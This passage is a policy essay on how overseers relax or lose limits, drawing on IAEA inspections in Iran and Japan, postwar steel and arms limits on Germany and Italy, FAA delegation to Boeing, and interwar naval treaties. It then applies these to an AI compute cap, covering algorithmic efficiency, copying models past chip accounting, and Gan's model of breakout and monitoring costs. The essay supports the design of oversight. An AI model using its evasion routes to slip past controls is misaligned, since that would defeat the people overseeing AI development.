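### Release and reimposition in Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and other powers tested whether overseers can restore limits after lifting them. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A bomb needs about 90 per cent. In exchange, Iran got relief from six earlier Security Council resolutions, which could be reversed. The IAEA created a special office of more than 250 people to check compliance, and they monitored things inspectors do not usually cover, such as centrifuge parts in storage.

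The United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. Iran had still not explained traces of undeclared material at three places. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed that these places were part of a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The head of the IAEA said he could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful unless Iran helped to resolve such questions.

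In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety (IAEA, 2025). In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. In November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged facilities.

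Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used the agreement's snapback procedure to bring back the old UN restrictions. The *U.S. Statement* to the IAEA board in November treated all six resolutions as in force again and supported a new requirement that the agency report on them. In ILNA's *یادداشت توضیحی در مورد گزارش مدیرکل آژانس به شورای حکام*, a note from 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna argues that the reimposition has no legal basis and that some permanent members of the Security Council also reject it. The mission also says Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement because of the snapback and the board resolution that followed.

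So the legal limits on Iran grew stricter while the IAEA became less able to check compliance. Snapback contributed to this, but the bombing had already driven the inspectors out, and a second war began in February 2026. By June 2026 inspectors had gone a year without access to the most sensitive sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, says the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify, including the 440 kilograms. Later that month Washington and Tehran were negotiating a permanent settlement. Iran was offering a pledge not to build a nuclear weapon, which the IAEA's head said would need "very strong" verification, according to Digital Journal's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong'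 verification* (2026).

A treaty could end some limits after ten years or as soon as the IAEA drew the broader conclusion, whichever came first. This would give the state a reason to open up to inspectors early. But the fixed date would also release a state that had never satisfied them. A 2025 date, for example, would have released Iran. Requiring both the date and the conclusion would prevent this, but a state might refuse to sign if it could not be sure that the limits would ever end.

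Making release depend on the conclusion would also make mistakes more dangerous and give governments on both sides much more reason to lobby the inspectors. At present, a mistaken conclusion means fewer inspections, which the IAEA can add back. If the conclusion also lifted a cap on enrichment, a state could build up a stockpile before anyone corrected the mistake.

### What lighter inspection depends on

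Nuclear material suits this system unusually well because it is hard to make, a bomb needs kilograms of it, and it gives off radiation that instruments can measure without an inspector present. Japan reported holding 212,923 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2025. Most of that was in spent fuel at power reactors, and nobody can use it in a weapon without first separating it from the fuel in a large, conspicuous plant. Inspectors could therefore visit reactors less often and still have time to respond.

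The IAEA also needs the legal authority to increase inspections again. According to ATOMICA, a safeguards agreement sets a formula for the maximum routine inspection at each facility, and the IAEA usually inspects less than that. Cutting visits in Japan therefore did not require amending the treaty, and restoring many of them would not either.

Increasing inspections also requires staff. Members have held the IAEA's regular budget roughly flat after inflation since the mid-1980s. Most of the staff in the special office for Iran came from other parts of the safeguards department, which did not get permanent replacements. Kikuchi and colleagues hoped that the inspection days saved in Japan would go to more pressing cases. That is sensible, but if a problem arose in a trusted state while those inspectors were working elsewhere, the IAEA might have the right to increase inspections there again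 but not enough staff to do it.

An AI overseer could apply much of this to chips. It could count them, have data centres report their use automatically, and replace most scheduled visits to a trusted developer with a few on random days. It would have to keep looking for undeclared data centres at nearly full strength, as the IAEA does for undeclared nuclear sites in Japan. But someone could copy a finished AI model and run it in another country without removing any chips, so chip accounts would not reveal the copying the way plutonium accounts can reveal missing material.

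## How overseers relax limits they could still enforce

The IAEA reduced its inspections in Japan only after it had looked for cheating and found none. Other overseers have relaxed limits without such evidence, sometimes knowing that the restrained party was breaking them. A few years after the Second World War, the Western Allies loosened limits they had only recently imposed on Germany and Italy, because they needed German steel and a stronger Italian army. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, has let Boeing do some of the FAA's checks on Boeing aircraft. These overseers could still have enforced their limits, but doing so had become a burden to them.

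### The steel ceiling in occupied Germany

The Allies capped German steel production rather than banning it, because Germany needed steel for railways and farm machinery, even though it could also be used for tanks. This is the closest historical precedent for a cap on compute, which also has both harmless and dangerous uses. In early 1946, after four months of debate, the four occupying powers agreed to let Germany make 5.8 million tons a year. Time put this at about a quarter of the prewar level and reported that the Soviet Union had originally proposed 3 million tons and Britain 12 million. The powers also limited Germany's steelmaking capacity to 7.5 million tons.

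In August 1947 the United States and Britain set a new steel limit of 10.7 million tons a year for their own two zones, nearly double the 5.8 million tons the four powers had allowed for all of Germany. German History in Documents and Images' *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) gives their reasons. They had worked out that the old limit was too low even for the modest economy of the original plan. The two zones had at least 6 million more people than in 1936 and could not feed themselves. They needed about $2 billion of imports a year and would have to pay for them largely by exporting metals, machinery and chemicals, whose production the 1946 plan had cut most. Until the zones could pay for their imports, the occupying powers would have to keep advancing them money.

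This argument did not depend on Germans having become more trustworthy. The two governments wrote that their objectives, including eliminating Germany's capacity for war, had not changed.

In April 1949 the three Western powers set a ceiling of 11.1 million tons on West German steel production, which was barely an increase because it also covered the French zone. That November they agreed to stop dismantling seven steel plants they had meant to take as reparations, but they kept the ceiling. The US State Department's *Secretary of State to the President and the Acting Secretary of State* (1949) contains draft orders for the High Commissioners, who represented the Allies in West Germany, to refuse nearly all licences for new equipment that would raise steelmaking capacity, and to act immediately at the seven plants if production exceeded the limit.

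In 1946 the Allies had capped both steel capacity and steel output, at fairly similar levels. Sparing the plants left West Germany able to make about 14 million tons a year, according to a 1951 British estimate, when it was allowed to make only 11.1 million. Steelmakers could therefore raise output quickly, without building anything, once the Allies permitted it or stopped objecting. A cap on the size of training runs would leave the same gap between what developers could do and what they were allowed to do if they could keep buying chips.

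### The exception for defence

The Korean War began in June 1950. On 19 September the American, British and French foreign ministers, meeting in New York, left the ceiling unchanged but agreed that West Germany could exceed it to make up for steel it exported or devoted to Western defence.

| Date | Area | Limit on steel output, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | All of Germany | 5.8 million |
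| August 1947 | American and British zones | 10.7 million |
| April 1949 | The three Western zones | 11.1 million |
| September 1950 | West Germany | 11.1 million, plus steel for defence |
| July 1952 | West Germany | None |

West Germany made 12.1 million tons of steel in 1950, according to Hansard (1951). The new exception probably does not explain all of the excess. If steelmakers had kept to the pace of the ceiling until 19 September, they would have had to produce at an annual rate of nearly 15 million tons for the rest of the year to reach that total, more than the British thought they could make. They had therefore almost certainly been producing faster than the ceiling allowed before the ministers relaxed it. The ministers did so less than a year after the Allies had promised immediate action against any excess.

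In 1951 West Germany's output rose to 13.5 million tons, 2.4 million above the ceiling. According to Hansard, a British minister said that 2.5 million tons had gone to countries in the Western defence effort in eleven months of that year as "direct and indirect exports". By these figures, West Germany was using the exception as the Allies intended.

In July 1951 a British MP complained that the steel Germany made beyond 11.1 million tons was helping its carmakers compete with British ones abroad. According to Hansard, the minister replied that the Germans could use the first 11.1 million tons however they liked, but that the extra steel had to meet defence needs. Both could have been right, because each extra ton used for defence freed another ton for cars. Similarly, if an AI treaty capped a company's total compute but exempted military work, the company could move its military projects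 onto exempt chips and use the freed chips for commercial models.

### Why the ceiling ended in 1952

By early 1951 the United States wanted to end nearly all limits on West German industry except those on armaments, atomic energy and certain electronic valves. The US State Department's *Secretary of State to the Office of the United States High Commissioner* argued that the limits gave Germans a widely accepted excuse for not exporting more of the goods the West urgently needed. The limits were therefore giving the Germans some leverage over the Allies. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, added in February that Congress and the American public thought the steel limits served no useful security purpose and hurt the Allies at least as much as the Germans (Acheson (1951), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*).

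France disagreed. It wanted German coal for its own steelworks, and it was negotiating the Schuman Plan, under which France, West Germany and four other countries would put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. French negotiators proposed withholding any relaxation of the limits as a bargaining point. American officials thought this was futile, because everyone could see that the limits would have to end once West Germany helped to defend the West.

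The three governments compromised on 3 April 1951. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement Concerning Industrial Controls* (1951) kept the ceiling but let the High Commission allow more steel "where this will facilitate the defence effort". The ceiling would last until the start of 1953 or a peace settlement, whichever came first, unless the governments agreed otherwise. The ban on making weapons without a licence would last until the peace settlement. The chief American negotiator had already told his French counterpart that the United States regarded the deal as only an interim measure (Holmes (1951), in *The United States Member on the Intergovernmental Study Group on Germany*).

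The Schuman Plan gave France a replacement for the ceiling. Acheson expected the new authority to control the expansion of steelmaking in every member country and to share out coal and coke fairly. The UK Foreign Office's *Schuman Plan and Allied Controls in Germany* (1951) reports that French officials said in May that all controls on German steelmaking capacity should end after ratification. The treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community took effect on 23 July 1952, as Bower notes. Two days later, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement Amending the Agreement Concerning Industrial Controls* (1952), the three Western powers deleted both the ceiling and the controls on steel capacity.

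France replaced a limit on its former enemy with rules that also applied to its own industry. That made the change easier for both countries to accept.

### Trust and need in the German case

A British Cabinet paper of March 1951, *German Industrial Controls*, gives two reasons for relaxing the limits on German industry. The first is that the "rôle of potential aggressor" had passed from Germany to the Soviet Union. This is partly a judgement that Germany was less of a threat, but the Soviet threat also made West German industry useful. The second is that West Germany now had a democratic government, which is a reason to trust the country.

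The timing suggests that need mattered more than trust. The Allies nearly doubled the steel ceiling in 1947, before there was a West German government to trust. When that government took office in 1949, they kept the ceiling at 11.1 million tons. They loosened it a year later with an exception for defence, within three months of the start of the Korean War. France accepted the exception, although it was still suspicious enough to resist most other changes.

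Under the 1951 agreement, West Germany still needed a licence to make tanks, warships, aircraft or explosives. These surviving limits do not settle whether the Allies relaxed the steel limit out of trust or need, so the dates are better evidence. The Allies would have relaxed the steel limit first if they had partial trust, since steel is less dangerous than tanks, but also if they were acting from need, since the limit kept them from getting material they wanted.

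British officials also opposed enlarging restricted industries that could add significantly to Soviet military strength, in case the Soviet army overran West Germany and captured the factories. This reason for keeping a limit did not depend on German intentions. An AI overseer could have a similar reason to restrict a developer it trusted completely, if a foreign government might steal the developer's models.

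### Italy's 463 tanks

Italy was a defeated enemy, but its forces had fought alongside the Allies since 1943, and by the end of 1945 the Allies were giving its army and air force surplus equipment. The 1947 peace treaty nonetheless limited Italy to 185,000 soldiers and 65,000 Carabinieri, its military police. It also limited Italy to 200 medium and heavy tanks, a number France had insisted on, and banned bombers and submarines. Allied military attachés could inspect on site.

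In their chapter in Tanner's volume, Leopoldo Nuti and Ilaria Poggiolini describe how Italy at first reduced its obligations by negotiating with the victors one at a time, without asking anyone to revise the treaty. The United States gave up its share of the Italian fleet on condition that Italy scrapped the ships, then tacitly let Italy keep most of them. France gave up 24 of the 43 Italian vessels in its share and allowed Italy to keep 348 of the 977 fortifications along their border. The Soviet Union, however, insisted on getting its ships.

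In June 1948 the US embassy in Rome reviewed Italy's compliance with the treaty and found violations of 20 of the 27 military articles. Italy had 463 tanks, though some did not work. It was also giving military training to about 80,000 public security guards and 36,000 finance guards, although the treaty allowed such training only for the army and the Carabinieri.

The embassy judged that some of the violations had helped Italy to protect itself against enemies at home and abroad, and put the rest down to causes such as carelessness, inefficiency and national pride. It advised against making Italy give up military strength, for example by dissolving the security guards, because this would weaken the country's resistance to attack "from within or without".

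Nuti finds that the Western powers put up very little resistance to Italy's efforts to avoid strict compliance, and that the inspection system quickly lost its importance. The Allies could have objected to the careless violations while tolerating the useful ones. But a common risk of selective enforcement is that excusing a serious violation, such as a tank force more than twice the permitted size, makes it awkward to object to minor ones, such as late paperwork.

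The United States then began pushing Italy towards the treaty's ceilings. Congress approved military aid for its allies in 1949, and by April 1950 the National Security Council, which advises the president, wanted a "liberal" interpretation of the treaty so that the aid could go ahead. Italy was reluctant to spend more on defence. In May 1951, after persistent American pressure, its government approved $400 million for rearmament as a condition of further aid. Italy's military spending rose from 3.4 per cent of national product in 1949–50 to 5 per cent in 1951–52.

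By the end of 1951 the United States, Britain and France had declared that they no longer considered Italy bound by the treaty. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did not join them. In 1952, after Moscow vetoed Italy's entry to the United Nations for the fifth time, Italy declared its obligations to the Soviet Union void as well.

Trust and need are more closely linked here than in the German case. The embassy would hardly have wanted to preserve a force of 80,000 armed guards if it had expected the Italian government to turn on the West, so some trust was necessary. But trust was not enough to end the limits, since the American delegation had not regarded Italy as a lasting military threat even when it helped draft the treaty. The change between 1947 and 1951 was in how much the United States wanted from Italy.

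### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

A regulator can also depend on a company it oversees to do some of the regulating. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets approved companies do certification work on its behalf. For example, Boeing staff can issue the airworthiness certificate that confirms an individual aircraft is safe to operate.

The FAA has twice taken away Boeing's power to certify its own new aircraft. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019, after a Lion Air jet and an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed, and for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality (FAA, 2025). FAA inspectors then issued the certificates themselves for several years.

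In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Federal investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, which Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) calls unprecedented.

Boeing could not certify new MAX aircraft between 2019 and 2025, so the FAA must have issued the certificate for the one with the missing bolts. Taking the work back from Boeing had not been enough to catch the problem. An inspector who signs for a finished aircraft has little chance of noticing a mistake that a mechanic made weeks earlier and that later work may have covered up.

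The FAA began easing both limits in the autumn of 2025. From 29 September it let Boeing certify some MAX and 787 aircraft again, alternating weeks with the agency. In October it raised the production cap to 42 a month. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that in May 2026 the FAA supported an increase to 47. In July the agency restored Boeing's authority to certify new MAX and 787 aircraft after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

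The cap did not always limit Boeing's output. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that output was well below 38 a month in 2024. In September 2026 the company was taking longer than planned to stabilize output at 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. When a regulator raises a cap that a company cannot yet reach, it gives up little control but doesn't learn much about how the company would behave at the higher rate.

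### Did the FAA trust Boeing or need it?

The FAA said it based each increase on evidence. Its inspectors reviewed the production lines before both increases, and Boeing tested its system at 47 aircraft a month before the final review in 2026. Boeing has said it will raise output by five aircraft at a time, about six months apart. It was also opening a new MAX production line at Everett, near Seattle. The line met an important regulatory requirement in November, but Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from there (Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

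The United States also had strong reasons to want Boeing to recover. The company had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order at the end of April 2026, and The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* notes that Boeing's sales had featured prominently in recent American trade agreements. In May, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters he was "absolutely comfortable" with the increase to 47. He also said, "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful" (Miami Herald, 2026).

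Bedford may have meant only that safe production is good for everyone. But a regulator that thinks this way will find it harder to refuse the next production increase, and outsiders cannot easily tell what result would have made it refuse. They would know more if the FAA published its criteria before each review.

The delays are some evidence that need was not the only factor. The FAA kept the cap at 38 for 21 months while Boeing was trying to repair its finances. In August 2026 it approved a smaller model, the MAX 7, after what FAA (2026) describes as almost a decade of review. The Allies relaxed their limits on German steel much faster once the Korean War began. The FAA had also imposed the cap despite Boeing's importance to the country, although only after a near-disaster.

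### Staff and expertise

The FAA argued that letting Boeing issue certificates again would free FAA inspectors from signing for finished aircraft. They could then spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, looking for trends and checking that mechanics followed the approved design. They would also check that Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. The missing bolts make this argument plausible, since an inspector watching the assembly would have had a better chance of preventing the mistake than one signing for the finished aircraft. The IAEA made a similar trade in Japan when it replaced scheduled visits with random ones.

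The trade works only if the inspectors move to the factory floor and the FAA keeps their posts. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, says the company will one day make 63 MAX aircraft a month, 50% more than the 42 it could make in late 2025. With the same number of inspectors, the FAA would have to spend a third less time on each aircraft or leave more of the work to Boeing. Taking the work back would also be much harder at that rate than it was in 2019, when the FAA did so for an aircraft that regulators had grounded.

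A regulator can restore inspection hours more easily than lost expertise. Boeing's engineers know an aircraft because they designed it, while the FAA's learn about it largely from what Boeing shows them. If the agency left all the analysis to Boeing, its own engineers would get less practice and the best of them might leave. The FAA could still legally withdraw Boeing's powers, but it would have nobody to do the analysis and would be less able to tell when Boeing was doing it badly.

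The review of the MAX 7 shows one way to avoid this. The FAA did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and other new or safety-critical features. A government that relied on AI developers to test their own models could likewise have its own staff run the most dangerous tests. This would keep the staff's skills current, but it would delay developers somewhat.

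Alternating weeks also allowed the FAA to compare its inspections with Boeing's, whether or not it did so. If FAA inspectors found faults in 5 per cent of the aircraft they checked and Boeing's staff found faults in 1 per cent of aircraft from the same lines, Boeing's staff would probably be missing some. The comparison would be weaker if Boeing could hold a doubtful aircraft back until its own week, so the agency would do better to choose aircraft at random. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by repeating a random sample of the safety tests that a developer ran on its own models.

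In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation to act on its behalf, but only for three years, so the authorisation will end in 2028 unless the agency renews it again. In the German steel case, the expiry date was on the ceiling itself. For a regulator that is short of staff, putting the expiry date on the delegation is safer, because if the regulator neglects to act, the company loses power instead of gaining it.

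### Were the overseers right to relax?

The later history of Italy and West Germany supports the Allies' decisions. Italy's rearmament threatened nobody, and Poggiolini calls the end of its limits a "peaceful change" that did not damage the post-war order. Making Italy scrap 263 tanks in 1948 and then pay for new ones in 1951 would have been perverse. West German steel went into rebuilding Europe. An overseer that never relaxes a limit when circumstances change can do harm. Keeping the 1946 steel ceiling, for example, would have left millions of people poor.

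But a good outcome does not show that the overseer had good grounds for relaxing the limits. When the Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany in 1927, they too wanted a useful partner and feared that Germany would side with Moscow, but the decision turned out badly. The countries' circumstances differed more than the overseers' reasoning did. After 1950, alliances, American aid and, from 1952, a shared steel market tied Italy and West Germany to their former overseers, which gave the Allies influence even after the limits had gone. Weimar Germany's ties to the Allies were far weaker.

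The Allies also had a better reason to let need outweigh caution than an AI overseer might have. They had capped German steel because Germany might use it against them. Once the Soviet Union was the greater threat, that steel was less dangerous to the Allies and could help defend them. A government might similarly decide that it needs larger AI models because a rival is building them. The rival's progress could be a sensible reason to reconsider a cap that the government had imposed out of fear of what a company would do with the models. But if the government had imposed the cap because nobody knew how to control the models, needing them would not make them easier to control.

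Delegation is easier to defend than tolerating violations, because a regulator cannot do everything itself and, as the Alaska Airlines aircraft shows, government certification does not guarantee safety. Regulators can also reverse delegation, as the FAA has done. But the agency acted on the 737 MAX only after two fatal crashes, and capped production only after a panel blew off in flight. A regulator of AI developers may not get a warning it can recover from. The FAA's treatment of the 787 is a better model, because in 2022 the agency took back the power to issue certificates in response to production faults rather than an accident.

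## Why a fixed compute cap weakens with time

A compute cap can weaken even if the overseer enforces it, every developer obeys it and nobody's trust changes. Nobody has to choose to relax it, as the FAA and the post-war Allies did with their limits. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Chips also accumulate in data centres, so a developer that eventually broke the cap could get ahead faster. The naval powers had a similar problem between the world wars, when they limited the weight of warships while engineers kept finding ways to build more capable ships of the same weight.

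### Tonnage ceilings and better warships

In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy began talks in Washington to prevent a naval arms race. On 6 February 1922 they signed an agreement limiting the construction of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* records. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, according to StMU Research Scholars, a student research site. France and Italy got smaller shares. U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) states that the treaty also capped the size of each ship, at 35,000 tons for a capital ship, 27,000 for a carrier and 10,000 for a cruiser, and barred the powers from acquiring new capital ships for ten years.

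These limits had a large effect on the ships they covered. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. But the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The blog goes too far in calling the ten-year building holiday a fiction on these grounds, since Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes the treaty as by far the greatest influence on battleship design after 1922. But it also describes the lack of restrictions on ships below 10,000 tons as the most notable gap, which the next round of conferences tried to fill.

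The powers also found ways around the limits on large ships. A commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists four. The United States developed technology to get more performance from ships within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty when it reached its limit. Only Italy's misreporting was plainly cheating. The commenter was skimming Wikipedia, so this is a weak source for the details.

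Farley writes in *How World War II Ended History's Great Battleship Bonanza Before It Started* that by the late 1930s Japan and Italy had decided to abandon the treaty system. Their decisions also loosened the constraints on Britain, France and the United States, and a new era of battleship building seemed likely.

Tonnage, like compute, is an imperfect measure of what an overseer fears. A navy that built a better 35,000-ton battleship was like a developer that trains a better model with 10^24 operations. The cruisers and submarines resemble the abilities that "reasoning" models can gain without a new training run.

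### Did building surge after the treaty?

Some people worry that chips would keep improving while a cap on AI held, so that when it ended developers could immediately train far larger models. This stored-up potential is usually called *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also posted on LessWrong, reports a search for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, which found no good ones.

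The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963 because the war diverted industry and builders of fast cars could not get the jet engines that aircraft makers were developing. Once they could, the record rose quickly for two years but never quite returned to its old trend.

Readers suggested the naval treaty, which the researcher had not considered. Figures for total naval tonnage seemed to show a surge after the treaty in the United States, and perhaps in Italy, but in no other great power. The researcher then decided the figures were unreliable because they mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed wrong by a factor of ten.

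One reader argued that carriers alone settled the matter. If a small escort carrier counts as 30 per cent of a full-sized one, the US Navy grew from the equivalent of 7.3 carriers before the war to 61.2 in 1945. Another reader replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, treaty or not. This seems right, so the naval treaty is poor evidence about what happens when a cap ends. It is still good evidence that competitors shift their efforts to whatever a cap leaves open.

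AI Impacts also gives a reason to expect less overhang in AI than in fast cars. Record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines improved regardless of what happened to the cars. But AI developers are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a cap on training would probably slow chip development too.

### How better algorithms get under the threshold

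*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If it grows by a factor g each year, a model that once needed k times the cap will fit under it after

ln k / ln g years.

Scher and colleagues take g = 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a model that now needs ten times the cap would fit under it in about 2.1 years.

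| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until a model that needed 10 times the cap fits | Years until a model that needed 100 times the cap fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 times | 30 | 60 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Only the threefold rate in this table is an estimate. The slower rates show what successful limits on research might achieve, and the faster rates show what could happen if AI systems took over much of the research, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

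The threefold rate is an average, and some progress comes in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An overseer would have plenty of warning that its cap was weakening if progress were steady, but might have almost none before a jump like this.

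The formula also assumes that developers can find and use improvements as easily under the cap as without it. This may be too pessimistic, because some improvements may help only in very large training runs or may need large experiments to discover. But the formula leaves out improvements made after training, such as giving a model better tools, so the cap could weaken faster than the table suggests.

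Scher and colleagues set their cap low partly to allow for progress of this kind. They note that DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times their cap. At the threefold rate, a developer could legally match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

The draft's other thresholds would weaken in the same way. After 4.2 years at the threefold rate, a developer could train a model as good as today's best legal one with fewer than 10^22 operations, and so would not have to tell anyone. After three years, a single H100 could do what the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities could do at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

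### Moving the threshold and restricting research

The draft treaty tries to solve this problem by letting its technical body change the thresholds. The body would see the code and data for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and it could test the finished models. If models of a given size were becoming too capable, it could propose a lower cap. In an emergency, its Director-General could lower the cap immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change.

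The weak point is how the Council decides. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each have a veto. A veto over changes helped to preserve the limits on Finland and Austria, but here it could undermine the limit, because the cap weakens over time if its number stays the same. A government that wanted larger models could refuse to lower the cap without having to argue for a higher one, and an emergency cut would lapse after a month.

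*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It would let a 15-member Council change the thresholds by majority vote, so no single government could block a cut. However, the United States or China might be less willing to join a treaty under which others could outvote it. The two countries could also outvote the cautious members if they won enough allies. A conference would review how the treaty is working every three years, but at the threefold annual rate, efficiency would grow 27-fold between conferences, so the Council could not wait for one before cutting the thresholds.

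A lower threshold would also do nothing about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them and train them further. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of older models, but better algorithms would weaken this limit too.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty also has to slow the growth of efficiency. The draft would restrict research into better training methods, training spread across many locations or on consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The technical body would class each line of research as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods from an approved list.

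These restrictions would have to be very effective, because the halt might last for decades. If the threshold never moved, limiting the efficiency gain to tenfold over thirty years would require holding growth to about 8 per cent a year. The recent rate is about 200 per cent a year.

Enforcing limits on research would be harder than counting chips. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and auditors stationed inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, which makes enforcement more manageable. But one published discovery could help every developer in the world, so the cap might still weaken quickly even if the restrictions stopped most research. The restrictions also have drawbacks of their own, and Scher and colleagues agree that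 restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### How chips shorten the time to respond

Even if the research restrictions worked perfectly and algorithms stopped improving, the cap could become less secure, because factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked them. As with West German steel, capacity could grow well beyond what the cap allowed, ready for use if a country decided to break the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they prefer to let people keep using existing AI.

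Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out in *Agreements Have a Clock* how this risk could end an agreement between two rival countries. Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. This is twice its original lag because the follower has less to learn as it gets closer and must rely more on its own, slower research.

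Now suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months, but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country could do research twice as fast with each year that passes. The follower's models remain as far behind the leader's as they were at the start. But if the follower starts a secret programme a year into the pause, it can do its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start.

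A *breakout* is a fast or secret move past a limit, meant to succeed before others can respond. The *response window* is the time others have to act before it succeeds. In Gan's main example, the breakout succeeds when the follower overtakes the paused leader. The leader can restart its own programme without delay, so it must discover the breakout within the time the follower needs to catch up, which shrinks throughout the pause.

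| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, findings a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breakout would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. Anyone who judged the agreement by the gap between the two countries' models would see no change.

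### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

The last column of the table comes from a game in which each government decides whether to join the agreement and then whether to keep it. Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both countries pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6.

These payoffs are for a government assumed to value survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4. It expects half of that control, worth 2, if both countries pause or both race. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing reduces the payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The payoff from a mutual pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

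If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A country that cheats therefore loses 1.5 if it is caught and gains 0.7 if it isn't. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, by the condition Avenhaus uses for inspections.

A shorter window requires more monitoring for the same chance of detection. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month it would produce against a cheating country. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383 / w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

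Gan sets the cost of monitoring at level m to 27m for each country, in the same units as the payoffs. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause over a race, so neither will accept a level above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At that level, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's window falls to this length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost each country more than the agreement was worth.

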